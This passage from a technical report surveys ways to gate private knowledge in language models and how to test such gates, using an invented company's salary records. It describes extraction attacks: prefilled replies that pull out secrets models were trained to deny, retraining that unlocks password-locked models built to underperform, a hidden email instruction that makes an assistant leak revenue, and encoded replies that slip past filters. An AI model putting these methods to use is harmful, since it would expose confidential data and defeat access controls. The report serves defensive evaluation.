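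Lu and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuned models, and a keyed gate could behave differently. The attacker supplies the answer and only reads its probability, so the model has no opportunity to refuse. But SudoLM's training lowers the probability of the true answer when the key is missing, which might hide the signal or reverse it. If the true salary ends up less likely than every invented one, the attacker can identify it just as easily. A tester should therefore look for the true answers at both ends of the ranking.

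### Models that deny a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it. The first gave hints about a secret word. The second followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing what the instruction was. The third gave advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. The training included examples of resisting attempts to extract the secret. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret from the output of each extraction technique.

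Two techniques worked best, each exceeding 90% success for both the encoded instruction and the user's gender. In one, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model finish, as in Saha and colleagues' attack on sudoLLM. In the other, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. This may work because the model has learned to keep the secret only when it speaks as the assistant. A random guess at the gender is right half the time, so 90% success corresponds to a recovered share of about 80%. For the encoded instruction, the guessing model had five attempts, and only the best one counted.

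The secret word was harder to get, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language raised the success rate. Many-shot jailbreaking didn't work on any of the three. Reading the models' internal states helped, but less than completing a reply did. Cywiński and colleagues suggest this is because a model can refuse a direct question without activating the secret internally, so there may be nothing to read at that moment.

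These models have no key, and their secrets are much simpler than a set of staff records. Both techniques also need an interface that lets the user write part of the reply or leave their own turn unfinished. Ordinary chat windows rarely allow this, but a company's own programs may, so the tester should check every route by which text reaches the model.

### Combining two models so that neither can leak alone

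Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *DOMBA*, try to prevent extraction by making sure that a restricted fact comes out only if two models both know it. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the access levels, such as departments, into two groups and train one model on each group's documents. Access levels that share secrets must go in the same group.
2. For each access level, take the model that has not seen its documents and fine-tune a copy on them. Both models in that pair now know the documents.
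3. When a user logs in, load the pair for the user's level and combine the two models' predictions at every token, leaning on the lower one.

The third step first divides each token's probability by the model's typical probability, which is the geometric mean *G* over the whole vocabulary:

$$r_i(t) = \frac{p_i(t)}{G_i}, \qquad p(t) \propto \min\big(r_1(t),\, r_2(t)\big)$$

Suppose Maria Okafor's salary could be any of 1,000 amounts. The first model trained on her record and gives the true salary a probability of 90%. The second never saw the record and gives each amount 0.1%. A plain average of the two would give the true salary about 45%, but the formula above gives it about 0.1%, the same as the second model alone. For a user from personnel, both models in the pair have trained on her record, so the combination gives the true salary a high probability.

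Segal and colleagues define a token's exposure as how much more strongly the combined model favours it than one of its two parts does, after the same division by the typical probability. They prove that no combination limits exposure over both parts more tightly than taking the minimum. In their tests, the largest exposure was 4.69 with the minimum and about 13 billion with a plain average.

Their other tests check directly for leaked secrets. In the secret inference attack, the attacker uses the model's probabilities to tell a restricted detail from a false one of the same type. The data were recipes and film reviews, and each kind of dish or film was an access level. The secrets were typical ingredients and cast members' names. For the canaries, they planted a phrase of seven random words 30 times in each level's documents. They tested each DOMBA pair on secrets from levels it was not meant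 to serve.

| Model | Secret inference, AUC (recipes / films) | Canary score (recipes / films) |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 0.81 / 0.83 | 14.47 / 28.03 |
| Plain average of two models | 0.82 / 0.82 | 14.82 / 23.88 |
| DOMBA | 0.54 / 0.62 | 2.88 / 2.44 |

For recipes, about one in 23,000 similar phrases ranked above the canary in the model trained on everything. With DOMBA, about one in seven did, which is too weak a signal to extract the canary. The AUC of 0.62 for films shows that some information remains. DOMBA predicted permitted text almost as well as the model trained on everything, and much better than separate models trained on one access level each.

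Segal and colleagues chose a 2018 base model with only 117 million parameters so that it would not have already learned about the films. Running two models also takes more compute than running one. Most importantly for a gate test, DOMBA has no key in the prompt and isn't trained to refuse. Its low canary scores come from pairing a model trained on a secret with one that wasn't, so they don't show how well a refusal protects facts that the running model has learned.

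### Tests on systems with a key

Two systems with a key have undergone extraction tests, and the same researchers built both. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, they sampled text from the model and searched it for names from the training data. With the right key, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced 5.92% of the names from court records and 4.79% of those from customer reviews. Without the key, it still reproduced 1.09% and 2.07%. The four smaller models reproduced at most 0.29% without the key, so a low rate on a small model may not hold for a large one.

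As the number of samples drawn from a model rose from 500 to 15,000, the attacker with the key went from recovering 3 pieces of personal data to recovering 46, while the attacker without it never recovered more than 3.

Membership inference had an AUC of 0.689 with the key and 0.628 without it. An outsider could still get some indication of whether a case was in the data, because the adapter for outsiders had learned the unmasked part of each document. Training that adapter with noise lowered the AUC to 0.503, which is about the same as guessing.

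In *SecureGate*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) use a similar key for organisations that train a model together without pooling their data. They report that withholding the key cut the accuracy of guessing masked details by a factor of up to 31.66 and the share of extracted personal data by a factor of up to 17.07. In one pair of figures they give, the reduction is sixfold, from 25.20% with the key to 4.20% without it.

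In both systems, people without the key reach an adapter trained on cleaned text, so the tests measure how well the cleaning worked and whether the right adapter answered. They don't show what happens when the same weights hold the gated answers and are trained to refuse, as in SudoLM, for which Liu and colleagues report no extraction test. The studies of ordinary models give good reason to expect such a gate to leak, but they can't be used to predict the rate. Training the model not to give the full answer might also make it less likely to complete the record, or it might affect only its replies to questions.

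### Planting canaries in a gate

The company can measure the rate itself, but it has to plan the test before training. It could invent 100 employees with random six-digit badge codes and process their records exactly like the real ones, including the refusals when the key is missing. Each of these canaries should appear as often as a real fact does. Thirty copies, as in the DOMBA test, would overstate the leak for a salary that appears twice. The canaries should also be spread evenly through the training data, because Lu and colleagues found that with a fixed learning rate, models were more vulnerable on the data that came last.

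The company then trains a second model in the same way but without the canaries, and can deploy it so that staff never see the invented colleagues. This means the test applies to the training method and not to the exact weights in use, which is acceptable if the two runs differ only in the canaries.

The probes should begin with the exact opening of each record, because rewording sharply reduced leaks in the earlier test on memorised email addresses. The tester tries the opening as plain text, inside a chat message that asks the model to continue it, and, where the interface allows, as the start of the model's own reply or as an unfinished user turn. The tester should also sample from an empty prompt and use a program to search the output for the planted codes and the 400 real facts.

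To score a canary, it is enough to rank the real code among 10,000 random codes instead of a million, which makes the highest possible score about 13. The comparison needs three conditions, as in these invented results:

| Canary score without the key | With the key | Second model, trained without canaries | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | This probe finds no trace of the codes without the key |
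| 12 | 12 | 1 | The codes are open to anyone who can read probabilities, even if the model refuses to write them |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | The model never learned the codes, so the test shows nothing |
| 9 | 12 | 9 | The codes were guessable from the record, so the canaries need replacing |

A score far below what chance allows, with nearly every code ranked close to last, is also a leak, for the reason given for SudoLM's salaries. The tester should separately count the codes that the model writes out in full. If it writes out none of the 100, the same probe could still draw out up to about 3% of facts trained the same way.

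For membership inference, the tester compares the 100 planted records with records of the same form that no model has trained on. With only 100 of these unseen records, a 1% error rate would correspond to a single record. Inventing 1,000 takes almost no work, because no model has to train on them.

Canaries won't reveal a backdoor planted by the base model's supplier, because the company doesn't know the trigger. The company should guard against that attack by leaving users' questions out of its training loss.

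## Choosing where to enforce the gate

Nearly all the attacks so far work through the prompt. Someone who can also train the model further can more simply fine-tune it on a few of the answers it should withhold, to get it to give the others too. If attackers can reach the weights, a gate in the weights has to withstand this attack as well. If the gate fails against either prompts or further training, the owner has to enforce access outside the weights.

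### Retraining a locked model

Greenblatt and colleagues ran this test in 2024 on their password-locked models. One, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, imitated the much weaker Pythia-1B unless the prompt contained the password. They fine-tuned each locked model on correct answers to prompts without the password, then gave it new problems.

On tasks with long answers, one correct example was often enough to bring back most of the hidden skill, and 512 examples worked little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because the model learns much less from a single letter than from a page of code. The model stayed well short of the score it reached with the password on only one task, explaining the mistake in a faulty program.

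After training on examples from one branch of maths, the model recovered the other branches too. Training on one locked skill could also unlock another that had a different password. A company with one key for salaries and another for sick leave should therefore check whether training on leaked salaries helps unlock the sick-leave records. Examples from a subject the lock had never covered were not very effective.

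An attacker with no correct answers can try reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own attempts and trains it on those scores. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 attempts, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill in coding and in finding mistakes. It worked much less well in maths, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak that there were almost no right answers to reward.

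A gate that refuses may be easier to attack this way than one that gives weak answers, because the attacker can reward every reply that isn't a refusal without knowing anyone's salary. The model might then make salaries up, so a tester would have to check its replies against the true answers.

These models are small by current standards, and Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to make the locks resist retraining. They did test whether a lock is harder to remove if the model learns it from the start of training. In a toy task with 18-million-parameter models, such locks could still be removed, but this took two to four times as many examples as removing locks added by fine-tuning.

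The hidden abilities in these tests were skills, whereas a gate on staff records protects separate facts. Unlocking a few salaries might teach a model to stop refusing, which would release the rest, or it might teach the model only those salaries. El Feghali and colleagues argue that SudoLM has the same weakness as password-locked models because its key is also text in the prompt, but they cite the password results as evidence and don't test attacks on SudoLM itself.

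The invented company can find out with its own 400 facts:

1. Split the 100 employees in half, so that the attacker knows all 200 facts about 50 people and none about the others.
2. Fine-tune copies of the gated model on 1, 4, 16, 64 and 200 of the known facts, asked and answered without the key.
3. Ask each copy about the other 50 people.
4. Do the same with a model that never learned the staff facts, and use its score as the floor.

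Suppose that after this training the gated model gets 120 of the 200 unseen facts right, the other model gets 14, and the gated model with the key gets 190. The recovered share is (120 − 14)/(190 − 14), or about 60%. The fourth step is needed because training on 200 real records also teaches any model what a typical salary is. The company should also run the attack on an ordinary password-locked model. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the gated model is weak evidence that the gate holds.

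The attack needs either the weights or a service that fine-tunes the hosted model on examples the user uploads. Employees with only a chat window have neither, but a company that lets each department tune the chatbot gives its employees the fine-tuning service.

### Deciding access outside the model

The strictest alternative is a rule that ordinary software enforces before the model runs. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document in its training data. Under this rule, only the personnel office could use a chatbot trained on everyone's salary, however reliably the chatbot refuses to reveal salaries.

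An authorised user gains nothing by retraining the model, jailbreaking it or prompting it to complete records from their first few words, because it contains no private data that they couldn't already read. This is the only option whose security doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Bhatt and colleagues contrast it with filters and special training methods, which they call probabilistic because each stops a leak only some of the time. They also doubt that differential privacy, which adds noise during training, would be enough. It normally protects one record at a time, but a department's confidential data consists of many related records, and protecting them as a group takes so much noise that the model is no longer useful.

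The price is that each model covers fewer documents or serves fewer people. A model for the whole company can learn only from documents that the whole company may read, and a model that has learned from the personnel files serves only a dozen people. When the administrator names the group, the choice of documents is easy, since the system takes everything that all its members may read. When the administrator doesn't, Bhatt and colleagues look for a large group of people and a large set of documents such that everyone in the group may read everything in the set. Finding the largest such pair is a hard computing problem, so they use a shortcut:

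1. Take each distinct access list in the company's file system.
2. Collect every document that everyone on the list may read.
3. Add anyone else who may read all of those documents.
4. Drop pairs with too few people or documents, and keep the one where people times documents is largest.

Suppose all 100 employees at the invented company may read 60 handbook pages, and the 12 people in personnel may also read 100 staff records. Multiplying the number of readers by the number of items in each model gives the handbook model a score of 100 × 60 = 6,000 and the personnel model a score of 12 × 160 = 1,920. The shortcut therefore picks the handbook model, and no model includes the staff records unless somebody asks for a personnel model.

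Microsoft uses a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies fine-tune models on their own documents. Bhatt and colleagues don't measure how much an unauthorised user could extract from a model that breaks the rule, and rely instead on earlier studies of memorisation. They do demonstrate a leak from an assistant that looks up documents while it writes. Bob sends Alice an email proposing a meeting, with a hidden instruction to find a project's revenue in millions and suggest that number as the day of the month. Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply, and it proposes 7 May. Bob now knows that the revenue is $7 million, and Alice read the draft without noticing the leak.

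The proposed remedy is to let the assistant use a document only if everyone who will see the reply may read it. The software would then have left out the revenue because Bob had no right to see it, whether or not anyone spotted the hidden instruction. If any recipient works outside the company, the assistant has to use a public model that wasn't trained on private data.

The guarantee depends on the access lists being correct. If someone shares the personnel folder with the whole company by mistake, the rule will admit everyone to the model. Microsoft's *FineACL* project, which developed this approach, also studies extraction attacks that such errors make possible. When an employee leaves the personnel department, the company can withdraw their access to the model, but when it restricts a document, it has to retrain or withdraw every model trained on that document. The rule does not protect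 a stolen copy of the weights.

For 400 short facts, the company may not need to train anything. Fine-tuning teaches a model a company's vocabulary and habits better than looking up documents does, according to work that Bhatt and colleagues cite, and it shortens the prompts. But a salary is a single number that changes every year. A database can check the login, return the current figure and delete the old one after a pay rise. Using one is probably the best choice for the invented company, and a trained gate is worth the trouble only for knowledge that doesn't fit into records.

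### Routing each request to an adapter

The clearance rule can also apply to adapters, which need far fewer resources than whole models. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* fits this pattern because its base model is never trained on the private documents. The key only selects between an adapter trained on those documents and one trained on copies with the names masked.

An attacker without the key guessed 12% of the names in the court records correctly, against 29% with it, but clues in the surrounding text could account for some of the 12%. Adapters trained only on customer reviews or company emails guessed 8% and 10% of the court names, so most of the 12% seems to need no access to the court records. The rates are consistent with samples of only 50 to 80 names, so differences of a few points are unreliable. The gap was wider in a larger model, Qwen3-8B, at 53% with the key and 7.5% without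 it.

The attackers in this study had no access to the weights, and the study doesn't test retraining. Someone with only the base model and the masked adapter could retrain them indefinitely and would find only the names that the masking had missed. Someone with the other adapter could attach it without retraining or using the key. The developers argue that an attacker with the weights can't work out the key, which has about 119 bits of randomness. That is true, but it gives little protection if the attacker also has the other adapter.

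Two adapters and the routing network add only 0.8% to 1.3% to the model's size. Choosing the adapter takes about 18 milliseconds, which adds less than 4% to the total reply time but makes up 42% to 50% of the wait for the first word.

Zhang and colleagues, who built the activation-anchor gate, object that all methods that store separate weights for each role take more work to maintain as the number of roles grows. AdapterSwap, an earlier design described by Almheiri and colleagues, gives each access level its own adapter and combines the ones a user is allowed to use. Combining them is the difficult part because separately trained adapters can interfere with each other, as Locket's merged adapters showed.

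### Filtering questions and answers

An owner can put a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, in front of the chatbot to stop suspicious questions and another behind it to stop replies that reveal too much. These filters work with any chatbot, even one whose supplier doesn't share the weights. The owner can also update them in an afternoon when a new attack appears, whereas changing a trained refusal takes another round of training and tests.

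For short facts, the output filter can be ordinary code. The invented company knows all 400 answers, so the filter can look for Maria Okafor's name and 61,400 in the same reply and check whether the user may see them. This works even if a jailbreak gets the model to reveal everything to everyone. A general filter for sensitive data is weaker, as Bhatt and colleagues point out, because it looks for things like card numbers and can't determine whether a reply came from documents that this user may not read.

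A reply can also reveal a fact without containing it. The date in the email attack would pass any filter that looks for revenue figures. An employee could ask the chatbot to add 1,000 to every number, or ask whether Maria earns more than 60,000 euros and narrow the range with each answer. Ten yes-or-no answers reduce a range of 50,000 euros to about 49 euros. Filters on broad subjects also let through harmless answers that can train another model in the gated skill, as Kaunismaa and colleagues found in chemistry.

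How well a filter protects against retraining depends on whether the attacker has the model's weights. If the attacker tunes a hosted model, the filter still checks every reply, so it may catch what the model no longer refuses. The attacker could respond by training the model to answer in a private code that the filter would treat as harmless text. The tester should include this case wherever users can upload training examples. If the attacker has the weights, they can run the model without the filter.

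Each check takes computing time, and the filter sometimes blocks replies it should allow. If the chatbot sends 2,000 replies a day and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, users lose 20 legitimate replies a day. That is a reason to keep the filter narrow and to use it behind another form of access control.

### A key that rearranges the weights

Every approach described so far fails once an attacker has the file containing the gated knowledge. El Feghali and colleagues try to solve this with Tiered Language Models, where the key is a list of which parts of the downloaded weights to swap with each other.

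Each swap exchanges two attention heads, which let a model draw on earlier words, or two neurons in different layers. The weights in their released order are the public arrangement. By making all the swaps, the key holder gets a second model from the same weights, called the keyed arrangement.

Swapping parts of a finished model would only break it, so the training has to prepare both arrangements from the start. It has two stages:

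1. The model learns from public text in both arrangements. The weights that the key will move learn only from the keyed arrangement, and all the others learn from both. The public arrangement therefore comes to depend mainly on the weights that stay in place.
2. The private data then changes only the movable weights, again in the keyed arrangement, while the others stay frozen.

The movable weights are still part of the public model, so changing them could harm it or leak into it. The loss in the second stage includes a penalty against this:

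$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{private}} + \beta \cdot \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{public, before}} \,\|\, p_{\text{public, now}}\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token loss on the private data with the key applied. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the public model's next-token probabilities have changed during this stage. A larger β protects the public model more strongly.

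In the main test, a 180-million-parameter model learned 400 invented biographies, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. It reproduced all of them with the key and none without it. A 650-million-parameter model learned Spanish and how to follow instructions, again only with the key.

El Feghali and colleagues then tried three attacks on the biographies, all by someone with the weights:

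- Retraining on half. The attacker fine-tunes the public arrangement on 200 biographies and asks for the other 200. The model learned the 200 within a few passes but gave none of the others correctly, even after 100 passes. Two models that had never seen any biographies did exactly the same.
- Part of the key. The attacker applies a random share of the correct swaps. Averaged over 100 random choices, accuracy stayed near zero up to 90% of the key and then rose steeply.
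- Searching for the moved parts. Private training changes the size of the movable weights, so a simple detector found them with an F1 score of about 54%. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that are right. The detector doesn't show which part belongs where.

The first result is the best available on resisting retraining for a gate that leaves its facts in the weights, and the comparison with untrained models makes the test fair. But the score counts only answers the model writes out correctly, so it would not show if a true salary had risen from 5,000th to second place among the model's guesses. Ranking the true answers, as in the canary test, would catch this. El Feghali and colleagues also say that password-locked models do far worse, but they did not run the biography test on any. The locks that opened after one example were hiding skills, and separate facts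 may be harder to recover under any kind of lock.

The sharp threshold in the second attack offers limited reassurance. A thief would normally take the whole key, which is a file of about 6 kilobytes for this model. Someone who had 92% of it could try the remaining swaps one by one and keep those that improved the answers. Below 90%, accuracy on the biographies wouldn't guide this search, but performance on ordinary English might, because the keyed model has to predict that well too. An attacker could score a guessed key on public text without knowing any biography. It isn't known whether that score improves gradually with each correct swap, and El Feghali and colleagues list a structured search for the key among the attacks they didn't try. They also say they have no proof of security.

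The other limit is that both models are tiny next to the ones companies use, and nobody knows whether the two arrangements would stay as separate in a model a thousand times larger. The extra computation is modest, at about 5% for the keyed passes if they run at every twentieth step, plus about 6% more steps to match an ordinary model on public text. But the developer has to train the model from scratch, which rules the method out for the invented company.

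A key leak is also permanent. A company can stop accepting a stolen password on its own server, but it can't change the weights on a stranger's computer. Once one person posts the key online, anyone with a copy of that version of the model can unlock it.

### Keeping the knowledge in a part that comes off

A developer can avoid the problem by not releasing the knowledge at all. The simplest way is data filtering, which removes a subject from the training text so that the model never learns it. If some users should have the subject, the developer has to train another model for them, and each combination of subjects needs its own full training run.

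*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gets close to the same result in one training run with GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). GRAM adds a small, removable module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. When the training text is a virology paper, both the core network and the virology module process it. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time, half the time in the main test. On general text, training always updates the core and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

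To say how much of a subject is left, Roland and colleagues use the compute ratio. They record how the loss of an ordinary model, trained on everything, falls on virology texts as its training goes on. Then they look up when that model had the same loss as the one they are testing:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{training steps the ordinary model needs to match the tested model's loss}}{\text{training steps the ordinary model needs to reach its own final loss}}$$

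If the model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did after 6,000 of its 10,000 training steps, the ratio is 0.6. A ratio of 1 means it predicts them as well as the fully trained ordinary model. The ratio is more informative than the raw loss because a tiny fall in loss late in training takes a lot of computing.

The retraining test fine-tunes each model on a fixed sample of the removed subject and measures the ratio again. The table shows the results for a small model trained on children's stories, with four story topics in place of the dangerous subjects. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted subject. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the share of the distance to 1 that retraining closed.

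| Method | Ratio on removed topics | After retraining | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.780 | 0.870 | 41% |
| GRAM | 0.766 | 0.855 | 38% |
| Adapters on a model that never saw the topics | 0.692 | 0.774 | 27% |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.840 | 0.983 | 89% |

The filtered model closed 41% of the gap even though it had never seen the topics, so it was learning them for the first time. GRAM closed no more of the gap than that, which suggests that removing the module left little behind. The MaxEnt model recovered the topics almost completely, so it must still have had most of what it needed. The adapter figures are low partly because that model was weaker, with a ratio of 0.84 on the ordinary stories, compared with 0.94 for GRAM and 0.96 for filtering.

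The ratios on the removed topics are high for all the methods because a story about aliens is mostly ordinary English. The main test used an 800-million-parameter model and gated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM and the adapters again came close to filtering before and after retraining. Retraining again undid most of the unlearning.

Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models knew less about the removed subjects and regained less from retraining. This is partly due to the test's design, which always gave the attacker about 500,000 tokens while the training data grew with the model. If the sensitive texts grew in proportion, the attacker's sample was about 20% as large as the smallest model's virology data and 0.2% as large as the largest model's. An attacker who collected more text for a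 larger model would do better, and Roland and colleagues expect that even filtered models would then partly recover the removed knowledge. They trained the two largest sizes only once each, so those results are less certain.

Filtering can remove only labelled data. When half of the training data had no labels, the ratio on removed subjects was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. Filtering left the unlabelled virology papers in the general training data. GRAM used every module on the unlabelled texts, and the virology module seems to have absorbed most of the virology in them, since it already handled that subject.

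GRAM's modules also work well together, so a user cleared for both virology and cybersecurity can have both. Virology performance did not drop when all four modules were on, whereas adapters got worse when several were active at once. So far, though, the evidence covers only how well the models predict text, not whether they answer questions. It is also unclear whether later training as a chatbot would weaken the separation. Some subjects overlap so much that no method could separate them.

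### Hardening the refusal or leaving the knowledge out

Some of this work assumes that developers can make trained refusals strong enough. The best evidence for this is that Locket resisted automated jailbreaks far better than an ordinary password lock. A hardened refusal suits a service that sells features to customers, because customers never have the weights, and a small leak would lose the company some revenue but harm nobody. It also lets the model keep general abilities that would suffer if the developer removed everything related to the locked feature.

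Bhatt and colleagues reject this for confidential data. They think a user who shouldn't see a document shouldn't be able to reach any model that learned from it. The attack results particularly support keeping the facts out of the running model. Prompt attacks have become stronger after almost every defence, and a gate has to withstand all future attacks, as well as those in the test, only if the model contains the facts.

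Where to enforce the gate depends partly on whether the attacker could get the knowledge elsewhere. If Maria Okafor's salary is in neither the model nor the examples used to retrain it, retraining can't teach the model her salary. Virology is published, so an attacker with the weights of a filtered model can buy the papers and train the model on them. Leaving virology out only makes the attack more expensive. Leaving knowledge out of the model is therefore a nearly complete defence for private facts but a partial one for public science, where it may still be the strongest defence available for a model that anyone can download.

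The choice also depends on whether the owner can separate the restricted data from the rest. This is easy for staff records, which sit in their own folder with their own access list. It is harder for dangerous virology, which shares most of its sentences with vaccine research. That overlap is why GRAM's separation of broad subjects still leaves a good part of each subject in the core. In such cases, a hosted service would do well to use both approaches, attaching the module only for cleared users and using hardened refusals and filters to protect the restricted knowledge that remains in the core.

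Tiered Language Models fit neither view. The facts are present in the model and no refusal protects them, so the method's security depends entirely on keeping the key secret and on how hard it is to reconstruct. Until someone has seriously attacked a large tiered model, it would be unwise to release one containing anything that must stay secret for years.

For the invented company, the choice is fairly clear. The chatbot that everyone uses should learn from the handbook, and the server should look up staff facts for people whose login allows it. If personnel wants a model trained on the records, the server can attach a separate adapter for those 12 people only. A trained refusal is still useful as a second barrier, but the company shouldn't rely on it to keep 400 facts from their 88 colleagues.

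| Option | Attacker it resists | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trained with a key, as in SudoLM | Users who ask plainly or try random keys | Refused all 30 random keys; similar password locks opened after one to a few hundred examples in the tests by Greenblatt and colleagues | One round of fine-tuning, and another for each new key |
| Hardened refusal, as in Locket | Customers without the weights who use automated jailbreaks | At most 5% success for four attacks; no test with long conversations or retraining | An adapter for each feature and about a second per login |
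| Clearance for all training data | Any user the rule keeps out, and any it admits, including one who retrains the model | Follows from the rule if the access lists are right; Bhatt and colleagues measure no leak rates | Fewer documents or fewer users for each model |
| Keyed adapter routing | Users without the key who can only send prompts | *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* tried every token as a key, and only the real one worked; no retraining test | About 1% more weights, under 4% more time, and careful masking of the public version |
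| Classifiers on questions and replies | Users of a hosted model whose leaks are recognisable as text | Refused 99.92% of a set of chemistry questions, but permitted answers still closed 49% of another model's gap | A check on every message, and false alarms |
| Tiered Language Models | Someone with the weights but not the key | No unseen biographies after retraining on half, and almost none with under 90% of the key, in models of at most 650 million parameters | Training from scratch with roughly a tenth more computing; no way to cancel a leaked key |
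| GRAM with the module removed | Someone with the weights and a limited amount of text on the subject | About as hard to retrain as a filtered model, in tests by Roland and colleagues up to 5 billion parameters | A new training method, with labels for at least part of the data |
| Data filtering | The same attacker | The standard for the other methods, but weaker than GRAM when half the labels are missing | A full training run for each combination of subjects |
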